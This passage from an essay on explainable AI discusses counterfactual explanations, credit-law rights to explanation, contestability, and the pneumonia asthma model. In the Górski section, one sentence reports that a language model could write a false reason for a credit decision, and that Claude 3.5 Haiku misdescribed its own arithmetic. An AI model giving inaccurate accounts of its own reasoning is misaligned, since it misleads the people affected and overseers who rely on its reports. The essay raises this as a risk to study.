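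min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is large if the altered data still give the wrong output. The second, *d*, is the distance between the real and the altered data. λ sets how much the first term counts, and in practice a program raises it until the output is close enough to *y*′. To calculate the distance, they divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results. They measure variation by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a feature's values from their median. Without this division, a change of €1 in income would count as much as a change of one year in age.

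Suppose a phone operator scores applicants with the formula

score = 50 + 2 × (years at current address) − 4 × (late bills),

and offers a contract to anyone who scores at least 54. An applicant has lived at her address for two years and has one late bill on record.

| | Years at address | Late bills | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 2 | 1 | 50 | Refused |
| Two more years at her address | 4 | 1 | 54 | Approved |
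| No late bill | 2 | 0 | 54 | Approved |

If the MAD is 4 for years and 1 for late bills, changing the address history has a distance of 2/4 = 0.5 and changing the bill has a distance of 1, so the method chooses the address history. With λ at 0.05, it would suggest only 1.375 extra years, which gives a score of 52.75, still too low. With λ at 1, it suggests 1.97 years, and higher values bring the result as close to two as required.

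The choice depends on the comparison group as well as on the rule. Among students, who move often, the MAD for years might be 1, so the extra two years would have a distance of 2 and the method would select the late bill. The operator could therefore give the applicant a different explanation of the same refusal without changing how it scores her. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several counterfactuals, which helps here because both are true.

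Both are also useful. If the late bill belongs to someone else with the same name, she knows that correcting the record would get her the contract. If it is hers, she knows that waiting two years would also work, though that may not help if she needs a phone soon.

But she cannot learn from either counterfactual whether the rule is fair. Suppose two operators use this formula. The first tested it on thousands of past customers and found that people who had moved recently were much more likely to stop paying, even when their incomes were similar. The second copied it from a manager who wanted to keep out recent immigrants and knew that few of them had been at one address for long. Both operators would give her the same counterfactuals, because a counterfactual depends only on the scoring rule, the applicant's data and the way of measuring distance. Publishing the whole formula would not help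 either, because the formulas are identical. The operators differ in their evidence for the formula and their aims in adopting it.

Wachter and colleagues accepted that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias, but pointed out that a counterfactual can sometimes expose a problem. If changing only an applicant's recorded race would reverse the decision, the decision depends on race. The absence of such a counterfactual proves little, since each one describes only some of the things the decision depends on. A counterfactual would also not reveal the second operator's purpose, because nationality does not appear in the formula.

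### Asking for reasons

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) thinks that someone who asks why a bank rejected her credit card application wants "a justification in terms of reasons" and not only a causal explanation. He sees this demand as an extension of what we already expect of people, who have to justify their decisions more fully when more is at stake. He thinks the people who use an AI system, rather than the system itself, should be able to justify the decisions they make with its help. On this view, opacity is a problem because it prevents decision-makers from going through the steps of that justification.

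In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people such explanations because people have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, her term for being able to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules can plan around them before a decision, and can point out mistakes and hold the institution to account afterwards. Vredenburgh thinks people need to know both how a rule led to a decision and what is supposed to justify the rule.

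The two counterfactuals serve the first of these purposes quite well, because a customer who knows that late bills count can try to pay on time. The counterfactuals do less for the second purpose. She can complain that the late bill is not hers, but if she thinks it is absurd to judge people by how long they have lived somewhere, she has no reasoning to argue against until the operator explains why it does so.

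Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas made a similar point about law in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish between models that are inscrutable, because nobody can follow them, and models that are nonintuitive, because they rely on relationships that make no obvious sense. Explaining an inscrutable model may only reveal that it is nonintuitive. People who see the rule then judge it by intuition, which is unreliable. They may reject a real relationship because it is surprising, even though machine learning is useful partly because it finds relationships that people would not have thought of. They may also accept a plausible relationship that is a coincidence, or that works only because it tracks something like race.

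American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The official commentary on the rules says these must be the actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. A person who learns that a bank turned her down because her car is old has a true explanation but still doesn't know whether the bank had a good reason to consider the car's age.

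Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how and why they built a model as they did. The phone operator would record what data it used, which other factors it tried, and why it kept years at an address as a factor. Such records would distinguish the two operators in the example, at least if the second was honest. No method for analysing the finished model could recover this information, because it concerns the people who made the rule.

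Other philosophers focus more on the employee who acts on a model's recommendation. Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 that this employee can take proper responsibility for the decision only if she can assess whether the recommendation is good. They think explanations that state reasons would help her most, because she can weigh those reasons against what else she knows. A shop assistant who sees only a recommendation to refuse a contract has to obey or guess, but if she also sees that the reason is one late bill, she can ask about it.

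### Justifiable AI and the Consumer Credit Directive

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that European credit law should require this kind of justification. He thinks that the usual outputs of explainable AI, such as the weight a model gives to age, serve developers but give consumers little they can act on. A company that passes them on can claim to have complied with the law without helping the customer understand the decision. He calls this a "regulatory fiction". In one of the studies he cites, legal professionals received texts in which software had highlighted the passages that counted most towards a classification. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and were unsure what to do with the highlights.

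Górski wants what he calls "justifiable AI" in place of technical explanations. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, he starts from what we expect of people. A judge has to state the facts and the law and show how the judgment follows from them. Górski thinks a bank that refuses a loan should do the same, and cite the contract terms as well.

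He also compares a credit score to expert testimony. Polish courts do not have to accept an expert's opinion, and when they do, they cannot justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal just by saying that the score was too low. The comparison is good, but it does not support leaving the model closed, because a judge who adopts an expert's opinion should be able to say why it convinced her, and for that she needs to know something about how the expert reached it.

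The law he has in mind is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2023. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer has a right to human intervention, which allows her to

- obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
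- express her own point of view
- ask the lender to review the assessment and its decision.

EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to pass laws implementing the directive, and must apply them from 20 November 2026. A lender that turns someone down before that later date does not owe her these things under the directive, though it might under the GDPR. The directive would probably not have helped CK anyway, because its definition of a credit agreement excludes ongoing services that a customer pays for in instalments while she receives them.

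As Górski points out, the directive applies more widely than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. He reads "significance and effects" as a sign that lenders have to put technical details in context. That seems right, but a lender could provide this context, and explain clearly how its scoring affected a decision, without justifying the decision.

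Article 18(3) gives him better support. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. A lender's rule can fail to meet this standard. Someone who learned from an explanation that a lender had turned her down for moving house could use the standard to argue that her address history is not a relevant financial circumstance, and the lender would have to answer. European guidance on automated decisions, which Górski also cites, goes a little further by recommending that organisations explain why they consider each category of data pertinent.

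Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of a case and the output of technical explanation methods. He admits that they might invent things, and hopes to limit this with explicit rules about credit scoring. A greater risk is that a bank's model might write "your income is too low" when income had played no part in the decision, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic wrongly included carrying the 1. The customer could not tell from the letter that the reason was false.

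### When the stated reason played no part

The comparison with judges also supports looking behind the stated reasons. A judge might decide against a defendant because of his race and then write a flawless judgment. If this came to light, nobody would think her legal arguments were enough to make the decision fair. We usually let judges keep their thoughts to themselves because we assume that their published reasons influenced the outcome. Appeals and rules against bias exist partly because that assumption can be false.

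Fleisher applies the same thought to models by requiring that the reason an institution gives for a decision be the one the decision rested on. This accuracy condition is the most serious difficulty for anyone who wants justification without facts about the model. Suppose the phone operator tells the applicant that it refused her because of the late bill, but its rule uses only addresses. A late bill may be a good reason to refuse someone. She pays it, gets the record corrected, applies again and is refused again, while the operator gives contracts to people who have late bills but have not moved. She has wasted time fixing something that didn't affect the decision, and has had no chance to object to the rule that did.

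The operator could have checked its statement by removing the late bill from her data and running the model again. It would have to test the reasons together as well as separately, in case either one alone is enough for a refusal, as with the either-or classifier. A stated reason can leave out factors that made no difference, which is roughly the condition in Sullivan's test of idealisations.

None of this requires knowing what happens inside the model. If two networks gave the same answer for every possible application, as a clock and a pizza network can for every sum, the same reasons would pass the test for both. An accurate justification therefore depends mostly on facts about which inputs affect the model's output. The CJEU asked for roughly the same facts, though it did not ask for a justification. Mechanistic research could still help where there are too many combinations of inputs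 to try, or where a company suspects that its tests have missed something.

### Deciding again

An institution might answer that it does not have to defend the model's decision, because it can make a new one. A member of staff looks at the application, ignores the score, and refuses the contract because the applicant already owes the company money. Her reason satisfies the accuracy condition, because her decision rested on it. The model's reasons no longer matter, just as a lower court's reasons no longer matter once an appeal court has reheard the whole case. The law already provides for something like this, since both the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and the Consumer Credit Directive give people a right to human intervention.

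American courts have accepted a similar argument about COMPAS. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin, arguing that the company's secrecy prevented him from checking his score. As Górski describes the case, the courts accepted the lack of an explanation because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and did not need the score to justify it.

This works only if the reviewer is really free to reach a different result. If she sees that the model rated the applicant as a bad risk and then looks for a reason to agree, her decision still rests on the score. She might sincerely deny this, like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. An institution could test for it by giving two groups of reviewers the same applications and showing the scores to only one group. If the reviewers who saw the scores upheld 95% of refusals and the others only 60%, the scores would be influencing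 many of the decisions, and the reasons in the letters would explain less than they seemed to.

Even an independent reviewer sees only the cases that reach her. Suppose 1,000 people on low incomes apply from the north of a city and 1,000 people on the same incomes apply from the south. The model refuses everyone in the north and accepts everyone in the south. All the northern applicants ask for a review, and the reviewers uphold every refusal because the applicants earn too little. Each letter then gives a true reason that the reviewer acted on. But the 1,000 southern applicants, who earn no more, have contracts because the model accepted them and no reviewer saw their cases. No single decision reveals this unequal treatment. To find it, someone would have to compare how the model treats the two groups, which still requires facts about the model.

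Review can therefore justify a particular refusal without any account of the model, if the only question is whether this person meets a reasonable standard. It cannot show that the institution applied the standard equally. Review is also expensive, and a company that automates its checks on €10 contracts probably does so to avoid paying people to read the applications.

### What it would take to overturn a refusal

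Defenders of explanations often say that explanations help people contest decisions, without saying how. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to work this out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right and wants to know what to change, while someone who contests it thinks it was wrong and wants evidence to overturn it.

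They suppose that a lender approves an application if the estimated probability of repayment is above a threshold τ, and describe four levels of error.

- *Normative contestability*: the lender refuses someone who would in fact have repaid.
- *Epistemic contestability*: her true data put her real probability of repayment above τ, but the lender refuses her.
- *Somewhere contestability*: the model makes a wrong decision about some possible applicant with similar data.
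- *Somewhere inaccuracy*: the model gets the probability wrong for some similar applicant, even if the decision is still right.

The first two are grounds for overturning a refusal, but the last two are not, since nearly every model makes a mistake somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues use "normative" in a narrow sense. They judge lenders by the lenders' own aims, such as lending to people who will repay, and set aside whether those aims and methods are just. A bank that refused people because of their neighbourhood and predicted defaults perfectly would make no error at any of the four levels.

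Their central claim is that common explanation methods reach only the lower two levels, even when people combine them with sound intuitions about how decisions should work. In an example based on German credit data, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight in this case. The applicant might take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

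It does not, as a simplified version of their proof shows. Suppose each applicant has a single number *x* between 0 and 1, which is also her real probability of repaying, and τ is 0.5, so the lender should approve anyone above 0.5. Its model is faulty and estimates the probability as 2*x* for anyone below 0.5, and as 2 − 2*x* for everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. The first applicant can fairly complain that someone almost identical got a loan. But her real chance of repaying is 20%, so the refusal was right, and the mistake was to approve the other person. The counterfactual shows that the two decisions are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

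The German example is a little unfair to lenders, because Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and used a decision tree that they had let grow without limit. The tree classified 68% of the applicants in the test set correctly, but 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right slightly more often. The proof does not depend on the example.

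They propose three other kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The first is that equally good models disagree about the applicant. Suppose a lender could have used any of 100 models, all built in the same way and about equally accurate, and 70 of them would refuse her while 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is correct, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. This doesn't mean her refusal had at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her was correct, the 30 models that would approve her are the ones in error. But she can fairly ask why the lender chose a model that refused her, as a defendant could if equally accurate models disagreed about whether he would reoffend.

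The second is that the lender has wrong information about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see the data that a lender holds on them and to test a limited number of alternatives on the model. If the applicant for the phone contract can prove that the late bill is someone else's, and her score rises to 54 without it, the operator has to reverse its refusal or admit that it does not trust its own rule.

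This case also shows that explanations are more useful than the paper's title suggests. Trying out alternative data is a way of asking for counterfactuals, and she learns from the counterfactual about the bill that the mistake matters. That counterfactual would not have been enough alone, or with only a general sense of what is reasonable, but combined with proof that the record is false, it is a very strong argument. Freiesleben and colleagues say that explanations need to be combined with other evidence, which summarizes their results more accurately than the claim that explanations cannot support the higher levels.

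The third is evidence that was not in the model's input. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more information never increases the average error of an ideal predictor, which is a general reason to take such evidence into account. But most lenders have no model that includes it, so the applicant has to persuade a person, who judges how much it matters.

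According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three already, since it lets them express their point of view and obliges companies to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. They recognise that lenders will object to the cost of training extra models and answering every letter, and may worry about revealing trade secrets. They reply that the right to contest a decision means very little without such evidence, and that a lender who cannot provide it should perhaps not have automated the decision.

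## A pneumonia risk model, and whether one kind of explanation is enough

A model can be dangerous even when every record it learned from is true. In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer than a hospital stay.

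*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the methods produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk of dying to below that of pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home without that treatment.

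The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On one set of records, the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the network was ahead by only about 0.02. Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the network, but the researchers were sure it had learned the pattern too.

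The researchers knew how to correct the asthma error, for example by removing asthma from the network's inputs or retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If doctors also gave pregnant women unusually intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending pregnant women home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

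### A readable model of the same patients

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.9%) had died, and recorded 46 features for each patient, such as age, temperature and history of asthma. The researchers trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Their own model was an additive one, which gives each feature a separate score and adds up the scores:

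risk score = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆) + scores for 10 pairs of features.

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at. The graph for age is flat up to about 50 and then rises. The pairs allow for combinations such as age and cancer. The researchers selected them from 1,035 possible pairs by checking which ones improved the predictions. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−risk score)).

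Suppose a patient's other features give her a risk score of −2, which is a 12% chance of dying. If asthma takes off 0.3, her score is −2.3 and her chance of dying is 9%. At a hospital that admits everyone above 10%, she would get a bed without asthma but not with it. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
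| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, and the comparison does not include a neural network. The 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so a network might still have been slightly more accurate than the additive model.

The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but it was visible in a graph. A doctor could set the asthma score to zero, or redraw the graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues found two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these problems got earlier or more intensive care. The researchers did not confirm this explanation, and recommended investigating before anyone changed the model.

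Another graph showed that the model assigned the same risk to all heart rates between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero.

### A correct account of the model and a wrong account of the disease

The asthma graph describes the model exactly, because the number on the graph is the number that the model adds. A surrogate, by contrast, might disagree with the model. But it would be badly wrong to conclude from the graph that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Explaining why the model gave a patient a low score is different from explaining why she is likely to survive.

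Caruana and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the graphs causally. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the graphs for related features. For instance, the asthma score might have been positive if the data had included each patient's treatment.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that philosophers have worried too much about opacity and too little about this second kind of explanation. She thinks the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon with a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the two.

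Her first example is a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model gives a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies something that could cause segregation even without racist institutions. It does not establish that this happened in any real city, and knowing more about how the coins moved would not have helped. Researchers needed evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours influence where they move, which they began to get only years later.

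Sullivan then compares three deep neural networks that are about equally opaque.

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test says little about the patient. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions, as the pneumonia models did.
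- The third predicts from dating-site photographs whether someone is gay. Its developers took its success as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the cues it used were matters of grooming and photographic style, which have nothing to do with hormones.

People understand the networks about equally well but can learn much more about the world from some than from others. The pneumonia case also supports Sullivan, because the additive model was readable but still gave a misleading picture of the disease.

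It also suggests that opacity matters more than she allows. Doctors knew that asthma patients went to intensive care, but they could connect this fact with the model only once they saw how asthma affected its predictions. Sullivan accepts part of this point. She thinks researchers need a rough idea of what a network relies on, so that they can reject one that uses snow to recognise wolves, and that they can get this from methods that highlight parts of an image. In a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that the more harm a mistake could do, the more transparency and outside evidence a model needs. By that standard, a model that decides who gets a hospital bed needs a lot of transparency and outside evidence.

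### Why better models and better explanations would not be enough

It is tempting to think that the gap between model and world closes as both the model and the explanation improve. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that it does not. They describe a chain with two links:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation.

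Reliability, meaning how well the model's predictions match what happens, concerns the first link, and faithfulness concerns the second. Checking either link doesn't require looking at how the phenomenon itself works. Oh and Jin use three cases to argue that no amount of reliability and faithfulness can justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

In the first, researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers radiographers add to label the left or right side of the body, because the X-rays of infected and healthy people came from different sources. Explanations correctly picked out both the markers and genuine signs of disease, but did not distinguish between them. Further testing on X-rays from new hospitals exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance.

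In the second case, testing more patients does not help. Suppose that sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones for an X-ray, at every hospital researchers can reach. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as a network that detects the disease. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two networks, but researchers would have to create it deliberately, for example by editing an image. To do that, they must already know something about the disease.

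In the third case, the model has no such flaw and is right about every possible input. It could still work differently from the phenomenon, just as the clock and pizza networks do the same sums by different methods. A scientist with a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it would have to guess whether she had learned how nature works or only how her model works.

Oh and Jin agree that researchers can build causal knowledge into a model from the start, so that a faithful explanation of it describes the world, but they point out that the knowledge then came from the researchers. Likewise, if a doctor repairs the pneumonia model by redrawing its asthma graph so that asthma raises the risk, the graph is more accurate about the disease because of what she already knew.

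Their argument, which they present as a clarification, is sound, but its conclusion is limited. They accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses, provided scientists have other evidence to compare them with. The asthma graph raises a good question about the world, which is why these patients were surviving. Caruana and colleagues' answer, early intensive care, is medically useful, but to find it they needed to know how hospitals treated asthma patients.

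### Trusting a tested model without an explanation

Oh and Jin allow that reliability may be enough for someone who only wants predictions. Some philosophers think it can be enough for medical use too. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested for.

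Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view, called computational reliabilism, in 2021. It holds that people are justified in believing a model's output if a reliable process produced it, even if they cannot follow the process. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* summarises an earlier version by Durán and Nico Formanek, in which evidence of reliability can come from extensive testing and from checking that the results hold up under varied conditions. But Durán and Jongsma added that a doctor who is justified in believing a prediction is not automatically justified in acting on it, because she must still consider what would be best for the patient.

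Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that any scientific conclusion that goes beyond the evidence might be wrong, even one reached without AI, so it may be unreasonable to demand full transparency before trusting an AI system's output.

Most people seem to find this hard to accept when their own lives are at stake. Boge mentions a conference where attendees imagined that they needed cancer surgery. They could choose a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death, or a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody understood. All but one chose the human. If both figures came from similar patients, they accepted a much higher risk of dying in exchange for an explanation. But if the robot had operated only on people with small tumours, its 2% would be as misleading as the low death rate among asthma patients. Before choosing, the attendees needed to know where the figures came from, and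 they could not have learned that from either surgeon's inner workings.

Maya Krishnan doubted in 2020 that interpretability was the right aim. She argued that nobody has defined the word precisely enough to say when a model is interpretable. More importantly, people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and there may be other ways to achieve those ends. Researchers who describe the problem as a lack of interpretability treat one possible solution as the problem and may overlook the others.

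### What ordinary accuracy tests would have missed

Accuracy figures alone would have been misleading for the pneumonia models. Suppose the test records include 1,000 asthma patients, all of whom had intensive care, and that 90 of them died. A model that gives each of them a 9% risk matches the group's death rate exactly. Suppose also that 250 would have died without intensive care. A second model, which gives each of them a 25% risk, would be much better for deciding who needs a hospital bed, but it would do worse on the test. One common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). For these patients, the first model's error is 0.0819 and the second's is 0.1075.

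Testing the model at more hospitals would not help as long as they also sent asthma patients to intensive care. This is close to Oh and Jin's second case, except that using the model would eventually break the pattern. Once doctors used its scores to decide on treatment, asthma patients would no longer get the care that made the scores correct.

London and Durán do not have to defend the pneumonia network, because nobody had tested it for choosing treatments, which is what the hospital wanted to use it for. The tests measured how well it predicted deaths when doctors chose treatments without it. Doctors trust aspirin because people have studied what happens to patients who take it. A comparable study of the network would examine what happens to patients when doctors follow it, and would probably have exposed the asthma problem.

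It might also have killed people. With the invented figures, sending 100 asthma patients home would mean about 25 deaths instead of 9. Researchers normally look for a drug's dangers in cheaper and safer ways before testing it on patients, and reading the rules served this purpose for the pneumonia models. Caruana (2017) takes a stricter view in a lecture on machine learning in health care, arguing that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

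That requirement may be too strict, because a doctor could have found the asthma problem without reading the network. She could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the scores. With 46 features, she could have tried them all in an afternoon, although combinations of features would have taken longer. This intervention on the inputs provides a limited explanation of the network's input-output behaviour. So reliability may be enough without any account of the mechanism, but it has to mean more than a good test score.

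Krishnan's argument also fits this case fairly well. The researchers wanted to avoid harming patients, and readable graphs were one way to do that. The hospital could instead have admitted everyone with asthma regardless of their score, or asked doctors in advance which patients got special treatment. But these measures depend on someone anticipating the problem. Researchers on the 1990s project already knew about the asthma problem but missed similar ones with chronic lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues found by looking through the graphs.

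Readable graphs have weaknesses too. As Selbst and Barocas warned, people who judge by intuition may reject a surprising pattern that is real. In the additive model, for example, the predicted risk falls slightly for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is an error caused by having so few patients that old, but mention that people who live so long may be unusually resilient. A model can also have too many graphs for doctors to read. The researchers' second additive model, which predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms. Doctors are unlikely to check them all, so the researchers suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect each patient's predicted risk.

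### Four people with questions about the same model

The case so far has mostly concerned researchers deciding whether a model is safe. If a hospital adopts the additive model, other people will want explanations too. Suppose the model gives a patient with asthma a 9% risk of dying.

- The developer wants to know which part of the model lowered the score and how to change it.
- The doctor wants to know whether a 9% risk means that the patient can go home. It does not, because the figure assumes intensive care.
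- The patient wants to know how much danger she is in and what she should do. She may also be owed reasons for the decision, as the customer was in the phone contract case.
- The regulator wants to know whether the hospital should be using the model for admissions at all.

A list of all 56 graphs would help the developer but not answer the patient's question. This is why pluralists want different explanations for different people. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, develops their view using David Marr's levels of analysis, which we used earlier to distinguish the arithmetic rule from the clock method. He starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to a person who lacks the knowledge she needs for her role. He then matches roles to four questions.

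| Marr's level | Question | Who usually asks it | Answer for the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | Staff who enter data and read results | It turns 46 features into a risk of death |
| Computational | Why does it do that? | Decision-makers, regulators and the people affected | Its scores follow patterns in past patients' records |
| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | Developers | It adds scores from 56 graphs |
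| Implementational | Where does it do it? | Developers, especially of hardware | It runs on particular machines |

Zednik's own example is a bank's loan system, so the last column applies his scheme to a different case. The roles can overlap. A patient doesn't usually care which chips a model runs on, but she and the regulator may both care which country her records are stored in, because storage laws may differ there.

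Mechanistic research tries to answer how-questions. Zednik describes a study of networks that evaluate sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out the brackets first, in which case it should hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, reversing signs as necessary, and should then hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to estimate the intermediate value from the first network's internal activity, and found that the running total fitted better.

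The why-question is the most interesting of the four. According to Zednik, people answer it by looking outside the system, at the environment in which it learned or operates, and checking whether the system's behaviour corresponds to a real regularity there. This is a good description of how the asthma problem came to light. The most important explanation was about the hospitals that had produced the data, rather than the model's mechanism or anyone's reasons for a decision.

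But Zednik's framework leaves open which environment counts. In the hospitals that supplied the training data, low scores for asthma patients correspond to a real regularity, so someone could answer the why-question correctly and conclude that the model works as intended. In a hospital that used the scores to decide on admission, the regularity would disappear, so a doctor needs to ask whether it depends on what she is about to change. Zednik's "regularity or correlation" is too weak for this purpose, because the doctor needs to know what causes the regularity.

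### A social level

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, thinks that Marr's levels leave out a model's social role. People can ask whether a model is suitable for that role even if it works exactly as designed. Yao therefore adds a social level, and distinguishes four types of explanation by what each could help someone change.

- *Diagnostic explanations* identify what in the model contributed to a particular output. For the asthma patient, the answer is the graph that took 0.3 off her score.
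- *Expectation explanations* describe how the model behaves in general, such as by adding separate scores for most features.
- *Explication explanations* make an output understandable to a particular person. A doctor might tell the patient that her score would have been 12% without asthma.
- *Role explanations* place the model in its social context. The pneumonia model predicts deaths under existing care, so it is unsuitable for deciding who should get that care.

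The pneumonia model fails on the last type. Even if its developers could have correctly answered every question about its graphs and general behaviour, the hospital would still have been wrong to use it unrepaired. Yao compares investigating a model to investigating a plane crash. Reading the flight recorder is only the first step, because the cause may lie with the pilots, the maintenance crew or the rules they followed.

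Yao and Zednik classify LIME differently. Yao counts it as a diagnostic method, alongside others that reveal what happens inside a model. Zednik places it among the methods that answer what- and why-questions, which seems right, since LIME uses only the model's outputs. The difference matters because a developer who mistook a LIME explanation for an account of the mechanism might change the wrong part of the network.

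### Whether pluralism avoids the dispute

Pluralism would give the developer a mechanism, the doctor a simple model and the patient some reasons. Any of these explanations could suit its audience and still be false, even though pluralism can look like a way of agreeing with everybody to avoid deciding which explanation is the real one.

Suppose the doctor tells the patient that she can go home because she is young and her breathing is normal. The patient understands this and is reassured. But the explanation leaves out her asthma score, without which her predicted risk would have been 12% and the hospital would have admitted her. If the doctor instead says that she can go home because asthma lowers her risk, the explanation is faithful to the model but wrong about the disease. Asking the patient whether she is satisfied would not expose either mistake.

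Yao answers that understanding and accuracy are separate standards, and that a good explanation has to meet both. An explanation for a patient must be based on an accurate diagnosis of what the model did. This requirement rules out the doctor's first explanation, but the second meets it, because asthma did lower the score. Patients therefore also need explanations that are accurate about the world. Yao's role explanations could provide this, but only if their writers investigate where the data came from.

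A related objection is that the four people's questions depend on one another. The patient cannot know whether to go home unless the doctor knows what the 9% assumes. To know that, the doctor has to find out how hospitals treated the patients in the data. She also has to learn from the developer whether anyone has corrected the asthma score, since a correction would change what the 9% means. The regulator needs all of this and evidence about what doctors do when they see the scores. If the developer is wrong about the asthma graph, the other three may be wrong too.

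Yao accepts that the types of explanation depend on one another, but denies that any of them can replace the others. That seems right. The patient's explanation must be consistent with the developer's, but giving the patient more time to study the developer's explanation would not make it a good answer to her question. Pluralists can therefore hold that some explanations are better than others, but they have to give up the idea that each audience's explanation can stand alone.

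Those in the original dispute can still argue about which facts all the explanations must agree with. For the asthma patient, these are how the score changes when asthma does, and how hospitals treated asthma patients. An account of the network's inner workings could have supplied the first, but so could entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. Someone who thinks every good explanation must ultimately rest on the mechanism would need a case in which no test of the inputs would have been enough.

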